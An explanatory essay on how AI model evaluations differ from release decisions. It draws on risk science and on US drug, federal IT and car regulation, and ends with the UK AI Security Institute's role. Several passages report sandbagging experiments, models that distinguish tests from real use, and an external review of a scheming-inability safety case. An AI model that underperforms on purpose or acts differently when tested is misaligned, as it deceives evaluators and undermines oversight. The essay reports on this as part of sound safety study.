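# Evaluating an AI model versus deciding whether it should be deployed

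## What a test can tell and what a release decision needs

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards withstand misuse. A release decision settles whether people may use the model, which people, and under what conditions. Test results are evidence for that decision, but whoever makes it must also judge whether the planned users, form of release and protections are appropriate. A passing result is easily mistaken for permission to release because developers usually evaluate a model before they release it, and some governments now run their own tests in the same period.

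### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

In a capability evaluation, testers try to get a model to perform as well as it can. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models but has no say over their release, uses a simulated computer network called The Last Ones for this. The model has to work through 32 milestones of an attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. None of the models in AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

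A behaviour evaluation measures what a model tends to do when nobody is pushing it to the limit of its abilities. In June 2026 AISI published a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) based on the ways real users try to find out whether they are talking to an AI, covering five languages in text and speech. Chatbots are able to admit to being an AI, so the benchmark tests how they actually respond. The distinction between ability and tendency also applies to dangerous tasks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, points out that a system's success at a task does not show when it would attempt that task or whether its deployment would allow harm to follow.

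A safeguard evaluation tests the trained refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits meant to stop people from misusing a model's abilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites a public competition whose participants collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on commercial models from seven companies. The attacks show that the safeguards can fail, but not what share of ordinary attempts at misuse would succeed, because the contestants don't represent ordinary users.

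### What else the decision needs

Anyone deciding on release has to know who the intended users are, because a security firm vetted by the developer and an anonymous account holder may use the same model capability for opposite purposes. Scale matters as much. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a doctor using an untested diagnostic model, where the potential loss grows with the number of people exposed even though the model stays the same. The relevant safeguards are those operating after launch, with the real service's tools and permissions, and this set-up may differ from the one in the laboratory.

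A release decision also depends on matters about which a tester has no special knowledge. Releasing the model has benefits, including for people who defend against the misuse in question. There are alternatives, such as delaying the release or limiting it to fewer users, and attackers may already have a rival's model that serves them equally well. Somebody must also judge how much risk is tolerable in return for the benefits. The person or institution that decides must have legal authority to permit or stop the release and must answer for the outcome, and a laboratory that makes excellent measurements may not be in that position.

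### From measurement to conditions of release

Industries with dangerous products have a standard process for moving from measurement to decision, and Ziosi and colleagues apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Before any test, the organisation writes down how much risk it would accept. After testers have measured the model, analysts combine the results with other evidence, such as incident reports and data on how people use similar systems. In the risk assessment, they estimate how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. The deciding authority compares this assessment with the level of risk the organisation said it would accept. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and the analysts assess the risk again, because a safeguard may do less than its designers hoped. Some risk usually remains, and the deciding authority has to accept or refuse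 this residual risk. Acceptance often comes with conditions, such as a gradual release, a restricted list of users, or access only through the developer's own servers, where staff can watch for abuse.

Much of the difficulty lies in getting from a test result to a risk assessment. Ziosi and colleagues describe a simple case in which a moderately equipped criminal group attacks small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, using AI to collect email addresses, generate malware and write convincing phishing messages. A test may show that a model writes working malware. To estimate expected losses, an analyst also needs to know how many such groups exist, how often they succeed without AI, how much time and skill the model saves them, and what an attack costs the victim. Ziosi and colleagues describe one method that breaks representative scenarios into steps, estimates a baseline without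 AI, uses benchmark scores as stand-ins for the unknown quantities and combines the estimates statistically. Researchers have applied it to nine models of cyber risk. The stand-ins are a weakness of this method, because nobody has much data on how a benchmark score translates into a criminal's success rate.

Engineers in older fields make this translation explicit. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes how safety engineers tie what people value to measurable indicators and use probability to handle uncertainty, so that "acceptable" becomes a target rate of dangerous failures. The paper finds it unclear how far AI safety work does either. AI companies mostly base their thresholds (levels, fixed in advance, that trigger a stated consequence) on capability, so they skip much of the work of estimating how likely harm is and how severe it would be. They also choose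 the thresholds themselves, whereas in aviation the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, as Ziosi and colleagues note.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) write in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes road layout, speed limits and weather. By contrast, they write that people who work on frontier AI typically assess the model upstream, apart from any specific application.

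A safety case can connect evaluation results to a release decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Evaluation results serve as evidence, and the argument has to explain why they support the conclusion. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) does this for safeguard tests, converting their results into an estimate of risk through a model of "uplift", the extra ability to do harm that a system gives its users. The paper calls its uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but holds that an uncertain model is generally better than none. Ziosi and colleagues are more doubtful about safety cases. Engineers designed them for mature technology, and they lose value when the risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. A safety case cannot exclude a risk that nobody has thought of, and a polished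 argument may leave readers more confident than they should be. Whoever decides on release may still refuse it after reading a good safety case.

### The 1983 report and the objection to it

The split between estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it goes back to American chemical regulation. After bitter disputes over decisions on substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, Congress called for a study of whether agencies should separate the analysis from the policy. The US National Research Council published the resulting report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, in 1983. It defines risk assessment as the use of available facts to establish the health effects of exposure to a hazard. Risk management is the process of weighing possible actions and choosing one, taking into account engineering, economic, social and political considerations.

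The report divides risk assessment into four steps. Scientists determine whether a substance causes a given harm, relate the dose to the probability of that harm, estimate how much people are exposed, and describe the resulting risk and its uncertainty. A capability evaluation of an AI model covers something like the first step and perhaps part of the second. Estimating exposure, meaning who uses the model, how often and behind what safeguards, requires a separate investigation.

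The committee wanted the two tasks kept distinct but advised against moving assessment to a separate organisation. It argued that the tasks interact in practice, that a separate assessor would be less responsive to what regulators need and when they need it, and that reorganising would not add to scientific knowledge. It also compared several agencies and found no clear advantage in any one structure. The 1983 report therefore does not support the case for a testing body with no power over release.

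The standard objection to the split is that assessment also involves value judgements, and the committee conceded this. Where evidence runs out, an assessor must choose how to infer risk, for instance which mathematical model to use to predict the effects of low doses from those of high ones. The committee accepted that policy as well as science may guide that choice. AI evaluators face similar choices from the moment they decide what to test. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) considers how to choose between two evaluations of the same risk and concludes that, where the evidence is incomplete, somebody has to make a normative judgement about whether the remaining differences between them matter.

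Evaluators also have to choose how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, observe that tests with large computing budgets are informative about what well-resourced actors could achieve, while tests with small budgets are relevant to misuse by people with few resources. Choosing a budget therefore means choosing which attackers to worry about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 50% on this point because the developer acknowledged that other people might work harder than its testers to draw out dangerous abilities, but gave no reason to think its tests were thorough enough.

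Testers must also decide which error is worse, because a lenient test may miss a danger and a strict one may raise an alarm over a harmless model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

The objection shows that no evaluation is free of values. It weakens the distinction between evaluating a model and deciding whether to deploy it less, because even a well-documented choice of budget does not settle whether the public should bear the risk that the test uncovers. A tester can record the budget and the reason for it, and a reader who disagrees can ask for another run. The committee proposed a similar remedy in 1983: written assessments that state the basis for each such choice, independent scientific review, and common guidelines that settle recurring choices in advance.

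### A worked example

Suppose a model attempts a certain cyberattack 20 times in testing and succeeds 6 times, a rate of 30%. With so few trials, the true rate could be much lower or higher. The 95% confidence interval, by the exact binomial method, runs from about 12% to 54%. AISI noted the same problem with real tests in work from March 2026, cautioning that its samples were large enough to establish that more computing power helps but too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

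A simple formula turns the rate into a first estimate of risk:

Expected successful attacks = attempts × success rate × share not blocked

| Invented release | Attempts | Share not blocked | Expected successes at 30% | Range for 12% to 54% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few vetted users, safeguards on | 10 | 10% | 0.3 | 0.12 to 0.54 |
| Open to the public, safeguards on | 1,000 | 10% | 30 | 12 to 54 |
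| Open to the public, no safeguards | 1,000 | 100% | 300 | 120 to 540 |

The measured success rate is the same in every row, but the expected number of successful attacks is a thousand times higher in the bottom row than in the top. If the attempts are independent, an expected value of 0.3 means roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one successful attack, while an expected value of 300 means there would almost certainly be hundreds. The uncertainty in the measured rate carries over to every row, so the high end of each range is about four and a half times the low end. More testing would narrow these ranges. If the testers ran 200 trials and saw 60 successes, the interval for the success rate would narrow to about 24% to 37%, and the middle row's range to between 24 and 37 attacks, but they still wouldn't know which row applies.

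The blocking rate is also uncertain. If the 90% came from a test in which the safeguards stopped 18 of 20 attempts, the same method gives a range of about 68% to 99% for the true rate. The middle row would then range from about 4 to 95 attacks, even if the success rate were exactly 30%. The formula also treats blocking and success as unrelated. Attackers skilled enough to get past the filters may be the same people who get the most out of the model, which would make the estimate too low.

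Suppose better data removed all these doubts and left a firm figure of 30 attacks. That figure would not show how serious the attacks were, since it could count defaced hobby websites or hospital shutdowns. Perhaps 25 of them would have succeeded anyway with existing tools, so the release adds only five. Perhaps defenders with access to the model would repair enough weaknesses to prevent more than five. Two officials could agree on all of this and still disagree about releasing the model, because one would accept five extra attacks for the sake of the benefits and the other would not, and the 20 trials cannot show which of them is right.

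### Is safety a property of a model?

In the example, most of the variation in risk comes from outside the model. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this is true in general in their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They focus on misuse, and their main example is a phishing email, which might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model has no access to it. To reliably avoid writing phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. They make the same point about biology, where most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work, and about disinformation, where an adversary can have a model write true statements and add the misleading context separately.

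Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly downstream, in email scanners and lists of malicious addresses, and that red teaming (testing in which people play the attacker) should give early warning to those who build such defences. They recommend that risk assessors look at marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technology already allow. They suggest that the opposite belief, that safety is a property of the model, is popular because it would mean a company could test the model, learn whether it was safe enough to release, and know when it was liable. They grant a few exceptions to their own view, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it.

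*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI governance, makes a similar distinction. It treats robustness and the tendency to invent facts as matters of the model itself, and misuse, bias and loss of privacy as harms that arise when models, users and settings interact.

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two sides are close on this, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse is not useless.

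Models with downloadable weights are a harder case for them. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them has the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall such a model, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors them. In terms of the formula above, the developer gives up control over the number of attempts and the share blocked. The success rate may also rise, because users can retrain the model for the task. Once a model with a dangerous capability is released this way, the developer and everyone else have fewer options for limiting the harm.

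The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reserves full release for open-weight models whose residual risk stays broadly acceptable both as published and after someone has removed their safeguards or maliciously retrained them. If the risk proves unacceptable after release, only measures in wider society can still reduce it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore lists tests of worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining, among its priorities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for concrete, testable criteria for each release decision and would withhold any model that fails to qualify for safe release.

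A model's capabilities can rule out some release options, or make them reckless, but choosing among the rest still depends on context. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and other leading open-weight models performed comparably. OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could add new biological risk. How much it added depended on what people could already download in August 2025, which is not a property of gpt-oss.

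The early warning that Narayanan and Kapoor asked for has also become more important since 2024. They gave the example of an AI system that could automate a complex chain of attack. McFadyen and colleagues report that by spring 2026, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish.

### Why failure to find a capability is weak evidence

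When a model succeeds at a task, the testers know that it can do the task under those conditions. When it fails, inability is only one possible explanation. Even if the test worked, a small sample leaves room for doubt. If the invented model had failed in all 20 trials, the same 95% interval would still allow a true success rate of up to about 17%, or about 170 successes in a thousand unblocked attempts.

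Sometimes a test does not work at all. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a run of SecEval, a set of 2,189 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The benchmark limited each answer to five tokens. The service the researchers used to access the model required a limit of at least 16, so it returned an error message to every request and the model never answered. The scoring program stored the error messages as answers, found an occasional letter from A to D in them, and computed an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

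Even a properly run test can stop too soon. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits, on benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and added data from two AISI cyber tests. The models could summarise earlier work to keep going and resubmit answers repeatedly. On several benchmarks, scores kept rising well past the usual stopping point, and newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. The researchers deliberately kept their methods simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the same models.

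The token budget can have a large effect on a headline number. AISI measures cyber ability by time horizon, which here means the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 80% probability. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. AISI concludes that if the score is still rising when the test ends, it is a lower bound on the model's capability. Finding the true ceiling takes a lot of computing power, however. In the March 2026 cyber work, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so even modest further gains on hard tasks require exponentially more.

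A larger token budget does not always raise a model's score, which is why a negative result has some value. One of the models in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) improved only negligibly on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, when given a much larger budget. In AISI's own data, every model levelled off on a medical benchmark within the usual budget. A score that stays flat as the budget grows is better evidence of a limit than a single low score. It is not conclusive, because McFadyen and colleagues point out that a cap on the number of turns, or poor handling of a model's memory, can flatten the curve artificially.

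A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team prepared models and a second team of testers tried to identify which ones were hiding ability. In the first phase, the testers read transcripts, tried prompts meant to bring out hidden skill, and probed the models' internal activity for signs of deception, but they misclassified all but one of the models. Because the models were prepared for the exercise, the result doesn't show how often ordinary models sandbag, but it suggests that testers could miss sandbagging if it occurred. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before deployment.

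These doubts matter most when a safety case rests on a model's inability to do something. Google DeepMind had argued that a model could not scheme, meaning covertly work against its overseers, because it did poorly on tests of stealth and of awareness of its own situation. External reviewers judged this claim unjustified in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). A model with even modest strategic awareness would be able to do badly on such tests on purpose and would have a reason to, so the argument assumed the inability it was meant to establish. The reviewers would accept the narrower claim that failing the tests is evidence that the model lacks some of the skills stealth requires, but not proof that it could not scheme in real use.

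Companies sometimes release a model even though tests have not ruled out a serious risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, tests at several companies in 2025 could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies added safeguards and released the models.

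## Drugs, federal computer systems and cars: three ways to link testing and permission

Companies sometimes release a model even though tests have left a serious risk unresolved. Older industries make this kind of decision under fixed rules, which establish who sets the standard, who tests, who decides and who answers for a mistake. These rules differ across three American arrangements. A drug company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug. For a federal computer system, an official of the agency that runs it must sign to accept its risks, following guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. A shared programme called FedRAMP extends this procedure to cloud services. For cars, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards and runs crash tests, but a maker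 can start selling without its approval.

| | Sets the standard | Tests | Decides | Answers for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | Congress and the FDA | The company; FDA staff review the data | The FDA | The FDA for the approval, the company for the product |
| Federal computer system | NIST and the agency | An assessor | A senior official of the agency | The same official |
| Cloud service for federal use | FedRAMP | Usually an assessor paid by the provider | FedRAMP on certification, each agency on its own use | Each agency's official; the provider can lose its certification |
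| Car | NHTSA | The maker; NHTSA checks a sample | The maker | The maker, through recalls, fines and lawsuits |

### Drugs: the aducanumab decision

A drug company designs, pays for and runs the trials of its own product. FDA staff then review the data, and in difficult cases the agency convenes outside experts, who vote in public on questions it drafts. The vote is advisory, and the agency decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the use described on the label, including the disease and dose.

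Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is a monthly antibody infusion for Alzheimer's disease. It clears amyloid plaques, the protein deposits typical of the disease, from the brain. Biogen ran two trials of similar design, with 1,647 and 1,638 participants, and stopped both early because a planned analysis of the combined data suggested they would fail. Analysts later looked at each trial separately and found that patients on the high dose had declined more slowly than those on placebo in one trial but not the other.

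In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether they could accept the successful trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. At the same meeting Billy Dunn, who directed the FDA's neuroscience office, said the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy", according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. A surrogate is a measurement, such as the amount of plaque on a brain scan, that stands in for the benefit patients care about. On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved the drug using amyloid as the surrogate.

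The FDA used a legal route called accelerated approval, which has four requirements. The disease must be serious and lack good treatments, and the drug must be expected to offer a meaningful advantage over existing ones. The company must show an effect on a surrogate, and that effect must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease* (Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni, 2021), written by three FDA officials, explains how the agency applied these requirements. The officials agreed with the advisers that the clinical results were not convincing on their own. But the drug had clearly reduced plaque in both large trials and in a smaller early one. Across several antibodies of this type, greater plaque removal was associated with slower decline, and the earlier antibodies that failed had removed little or no plaque.

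Scans showed swelling or small bleeds in the brain in 41% of treated patients, against 10% on placebo. About three quarters of these cases caused no symptoms, and serious ones were rare. The officials also gave weight to the views of patients and families, many of whom were willing to accept an uncertain benefit in return for earlier access. Any brain function patients lost while waiting for a further trial would not come back.

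The trial data were the same in June as in November, but the FDA had changed the legal question from whether Biogen had demonstrated a clinical benefit to whether a benefit was reasonably likely. The FDA could agree with its advisers on the first question and still approve the drug on the second, so the vote and the approval do not contradict each other. The procedure is harder to defend, because the approval rested entirely on the link between plaque and memory, and the FDA did not ask its outside advisers about that link, even though they exist to answer such scientific questions. Cavazzoni acknowledged in *FDA’s Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease* that the committee had not discussed accelerated approval.

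One adviser resigned and called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history", a description Cavazzoni rejected, according to an article republished by the Genetic Literacy Project. The campaign group Public Citizen, which had already criticised the FDA for working too closely with Biogen, demanded that Dunn, Cavazzoni and the FDA's acting head be removed. Alzforum, a news site on Alzheimer's research, also reported that a senator cited the approval when urging President Biden not to make the acting head permanent. The critics knew who was responsible because the officials had made the decision in their own names and published their reasons.

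In July 2021 the FDA narrowed the label to patients with mild impairment or mild dementia, the group Biogen had studied. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided in April 2022 to pay for the drug only for patients in clinical trials, which removed most of its market. The FDA had required Biogen to run another trial to confirm the benefit. In January 2024 Biogen announced it would give up the drug and end that trial, citing changed priorities, not new concerns about safety or effectiveness. Two other antibodies that clear amyloid have since won full approval after trials in which treated patients declined somewhat more slowly. Those results partly support the surrogate, but nobody has established whether aducanumab itself helps patients.

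### Federal systems: the assessor and the authorizing official

For its own computer systems, the US government assigns testing and the decision to allow use to different people. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), a senior manager called the authorizing official selects an assessor, decides how independent the assessor must be and approves the test plan. The assessor checks whether the system's security controls, such as access limits and encryption, work as intended. NIST describes the findings as "a factual reporting", though the assessor may also recommend repairs.

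The people who run the system can repair a weakness or write a rebuttal, but they cannot change the original finding. After a repair, the assessor tests again and adds the new result to the report. The next step is authorization, and its stated purpose is accountability. The authorizing official receives the security plans, the assessor's report and a schedule for fixing the remaining weaknesses. The official weighs the remaining risk against the agency's need for the system and either refuses or signs an "authorization to operate", usually with conditions and an expiry date. Only the authorizing official can accept the risk, and NIST does not allow the official to delegate that decision.

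HealthCare.gov, the website where Americans buy insurance under the Affordable Care Act, went through both steps in 2013 under an earlier edition of this guidance. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the health department agency responsible for the site, hired a contractor to test its security. GAO's *Healthcare.Gov* (2014), an audit by the investigative office of Congress, describes what the tests covered. In spring the testers examined part of one module. In August and September they tested the eligibility and enrolment module, but software malfunctions hampered the work, and they did not assess the operating systems or network hardware.

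On 3 September the chief information officer of CMS authorized a limited version of the system with two high-risk weaknesses still open. CMS's own guide said not to authorize such a system, but the officer accepted the risk because there was a plan to fix them. CMS later took those modules offline when it became clear that the fixes would not be ready in time. A memo of 27 September, signed by Marilyn Tavenner, the head of CMS, gave other modules permission for six months and required a full assessment within 60 to 90 days of the opening on 1 October. It recorded that the contractor had been unable to test all the controls in one complete version of the system. Fierce Healthcare's *HealthCare.gov website security was at 'high risk' before launching* quotes the memo as saying that the incomplete testing "constitutes a risk that must be accepted and mitigated".

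Teresa Fryer, the agency's chief information security officer, had recommended refusal. Her testimony appears in *HealthCare.gov Launch* (2014), a fact sheet from the House Oversight Committee, whose Republican majority opposed the insurance law. Fryer signed a document about the launch, but said her signature only acknowledged the level of risk. CMS had added protections to the site as a whole, but in her view these could not deal with weaknesses that nobody had found yet because testing was unfinished.

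When members of Congress questioned the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, in October 2013, Representative Mike Rogers told her that she had "accepted a risk on behalf of every user", according to ABC News' *Memo Warns of 'Security Risks' With Health Exchange* (2013). Sebelius replied that security was checked daily and weekly and that the permission was temporary. Her department later told the auditors that independent firms had finished their tests and that no high-risk warnings remained open. The auditors disagreed, ThinkAdvisor (2014) reported, because nobody had tested every control in one complete version of the system, so there could still be undetected weaknesses.

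The contractor carried out the required assessment of the enrolment module in December. Security Magazine reported that Fryer then told Congress she would recommend a new authorization given the results. In 2014, GAO still found weak password controls and inconsistent software updates.

The NIST procedure lets an official accept the risk of launching a poorly tested system, and it did not prevent this launch. It did record what the testers had been unable to check and who went ahead anyway. Such a record can only inform the decision if the findings reach the person who signs. Henry Chao, the project leader, signed the recommendation that went to Tavenner, but later said he would have mentioned the risks in it if he had known about them, according to Nextgov's *HealthCare.gov launched with security risks, documents show* (2013).

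### FedRAMP: one assessment, many decisions

Many agencies use the same commercial cloud services. Under FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, an assessor examines a service once and agencies reuse the results, so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment. Under a 2022 law, agencies must presume that the assessment is adequate. Each agency must still do its own risk assessment based on the FedRAMP material, and an authorizing official in the agency decides whether to use the service.

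FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* states that "far too many people", inside and outside government, took a "FedRAMP authorization" to mean that the whole government had accepted the risk. The programme now calls its own approval a "certification" and uses "authorization" for the agency's decision. It also replaced the labels Low, Moderate and High with classes A to D, because an agency has to determine the impact level of its own system separately.

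In late 2024 FedRAMP's reviewers examined GCC High, a Microsoft cloud product for sensitive government data. According to ProPublica, they complained of missing security documentation and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved the product anyway. *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026) quotes ProPublica as saying that the approval included a kind of "buyer beware" notice to agencies and helped Microsoft expand a government business worth billions of dollars. The notice left the decision with each agency in principle, but an agency that trusted the approval, or had no staff to repeat the review, could easily treat the matter as settled. ProPublica also points out that the company under assessment hires and pays the outside assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to keep the client happy.

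The name change is part of a larger revision, the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which took effect on 4 July. Providers must now submit quarterly reports to keep their certification, and the rules specify when they must give notice of significant changes, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains. FedRAMP had earlier proposed dropping the presumption that every significant change needs advance federal approval, reasoning that an agency that authorizes a cloud service expects the provider to keep improving it.

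FedRAMP also replaced cloud services' schedules of planned repairs with a list of "Accepted Weaknesses". Its reason was that providers had mostly used the schedules to tolerate weaknesses for long periods. The new list shows residual risk more openly, but it may also somewhat reduce the pressure on providers to make repairs.

A new, more automated certification called 20x will replace Rev5. Applications for 20x classes A to C opened in August 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). The programme will stop issuing new Rev5 certifications in June 2027, and existing ones will last until at least the end of 2028. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* says that the programme will revise its rules every year to account for new threats and technologies.

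### Cars: public tests without permission to sell

A US car maker certifies that its own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA writes these standards, which specify, for example, how well a car must protect its occupants in a crash. The maker tests its designs and attaches a label to each car stating that the car complies, and the law forbids a label that the maker has reason to know is false. NHTSA does not inspect the car before it goes on sale, but later buys a sample of models from dealers and checks whether they comply. For exhaust emissions, however, the maker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency before it can sell a car.

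NHTSA also crashes cars to inform the public. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) describes how the agency runs cars carrying dummies into walls, analyses the data and shares the results. In the frontal test, the car hits a barrier at 35 miles per hour. Buyers see the test results as ratings of one to five stars. A maker loses customers over a poor rating but may keep selling the car as long as it meets the minimum standards.

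When a defect is found after sale, the maker must report it, notify the owners and offer a free remedy. If the maker refuses, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, which the maker can contest in court. The largest American recall concerned airbags made by Takata. The chemical that inflated them deteriorated over years of heat and humidity, and some airbags exploded and threw metal fragments at drivers and passengers. More than two dozen people died in the United States, where car makers have recalled about 67 million of these airbags, beginning in 2008. A crash test of a new car could not have revealed the problem, so an approval based on such a test would have missed it too.

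### Where the comparisons fit AI

US officials have likened government review of AI models to drug approval. The comparison holds for the reasoning behind a release decision, because the FDA weighs benefits as well as risks, can demand more evidence after approval and explains its decisions publicly. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, opposes drug-style approval for AI as heavy-handed, but credits the FDA's process with tying decisions to specific risks on technical grounds. He also argues that a vetting system set up by Congress would have to give public reasons and allow appeals. AI testing also closely parallels the aducanumab case. A benchmark score is a surrogate for real-world harm, as plaque was for memory loss, but AI evaluators have far less evidence for the link than the FDA had.

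However, drug approval depends on a defined use and a measurable outcome. The FDA could ask whether people with Alzheimer's declined more slowly on a standard scale. A general-purpose model may write software for one user, explain a diagnosis to another and help a third break into a network, so it has no single group of users to study or outcome to measure. A label listing approved uses would not stop an attacker. Consent also differs, because the patients who wanted aducanumab would have borne most of its side effects themselves, while the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model. The comparison with drugs works better for a product with one purpose, such as software that looks for tumours in X-rays, which the FDA already reviews as a medical device.

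The federal computer procedure most closely matches the distinction between evaluating an AI model and deciding whether to release it. An AI testing body could report findings as an assessor does, and a named official or executive could formally accept the residual risk. As in FedRAMP, organisations using the same model could share one assessment and each decide about its own deployment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a version of this for the US government's review of AI models.

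But an authorizing official decides about a particular system with a known purpose, and the agency can impose conditions on it or shut it down. A hospital or bank could decide about its own use of a model in the same way, but nobody in that position can accept the risk that a public release creates for everyone else. The assessor also works from a catalogue of controls. The security plan for the main HealthCare.gov system had 312 entries, and a tester could in principle check each one. AI evaluators have no comparable list of everything a model might do, and the safeguards they test against known attacks may fail against new ones.

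Car regulation offers a precedent for a testing body that publishes results but has no say over release. NHTSA's ratings help buyers even though they don't determine whether a car can be sold, and the agency can test a car without the maker's cooperation by buying one. An AI testing body can similarly buy access to a released model, but before release it needs the developer's help. Car ratings also address a narrower question. Crashing a car into a wall at 35 miles per hour is a reasonable stand-in for many real crashes, while AI testing has to account for people who are looking for whatever the testers overlooked.

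A product that behaves differently under test can defeat either kind of regulation. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. The cars had been certified for sale. AI models that can distinguish tests from real use raise the same problem, even if no engineer intended it.

Recalls suit AI models that run on the developer's own servers. The developer can correct or withdraw such a model for all users at once, whereas a car recall depends on millions of drivers visiting a garage. But a recall comes after the first injuries, so relying on one makes sense only if early failures are visible and limited. A recall also requires control over the product. The FDA can withdraw a drug and pharmacies will stop dispensing it, and a car maker can trace owners through registration records. A developer has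 no such control over released weights, because anyone who prefers the dangerous version can keep it and share copies.

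## The UK AI Security Institute: testing without a say over release

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models but leaves developers to decide what to release, much as NHTSA's crash testers leave carmakers to decide what to sell. NHTSA can also set minimum standards and order recalls, but AISI cannot. Much of AISI's work concerns models that have not yet been released, so it relies on developers to share them.

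### Mandate, access and funding

The institute grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He announced the institute that November at an international summit at Bletchley Park, where leading companies and several governments endorsed joint testing of the next generation of models. It opened as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025.

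In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) set out its approach to evaluations. It wrote that its tests were not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety, and that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe". It would give developers feedback but would not guarantee its accuracy. It said it was "ultimately not responsible for release decisions" and described itself as a secondary check, not a regulator. One reason it gave for these limits was that safety testing was a young science with almost no established standards.

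The institute could not test every model, so it chose those most likely to have harmful capabilities, judging by the computing power used to train them and how widely available they would be. It kept its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the results, and planned to publish only some of its findings, leaving out commercial secrets and anything sensitive for national security. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check its work, and the institute may have found problems with a model even if it published no warning.

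The AI Security Institute's current description of itself does not include the 2024 disclaimers. The institute now says it is a research organisation inside government that tests leading systems before and after release, informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and works with companies to make their systems safer. It says its access to unreleased models and its close work with developers enable it to "support their safety-related decisions". This wording gives the institute a role closer to the release decision than the 2024 wording did, but the company still decides whether to release.

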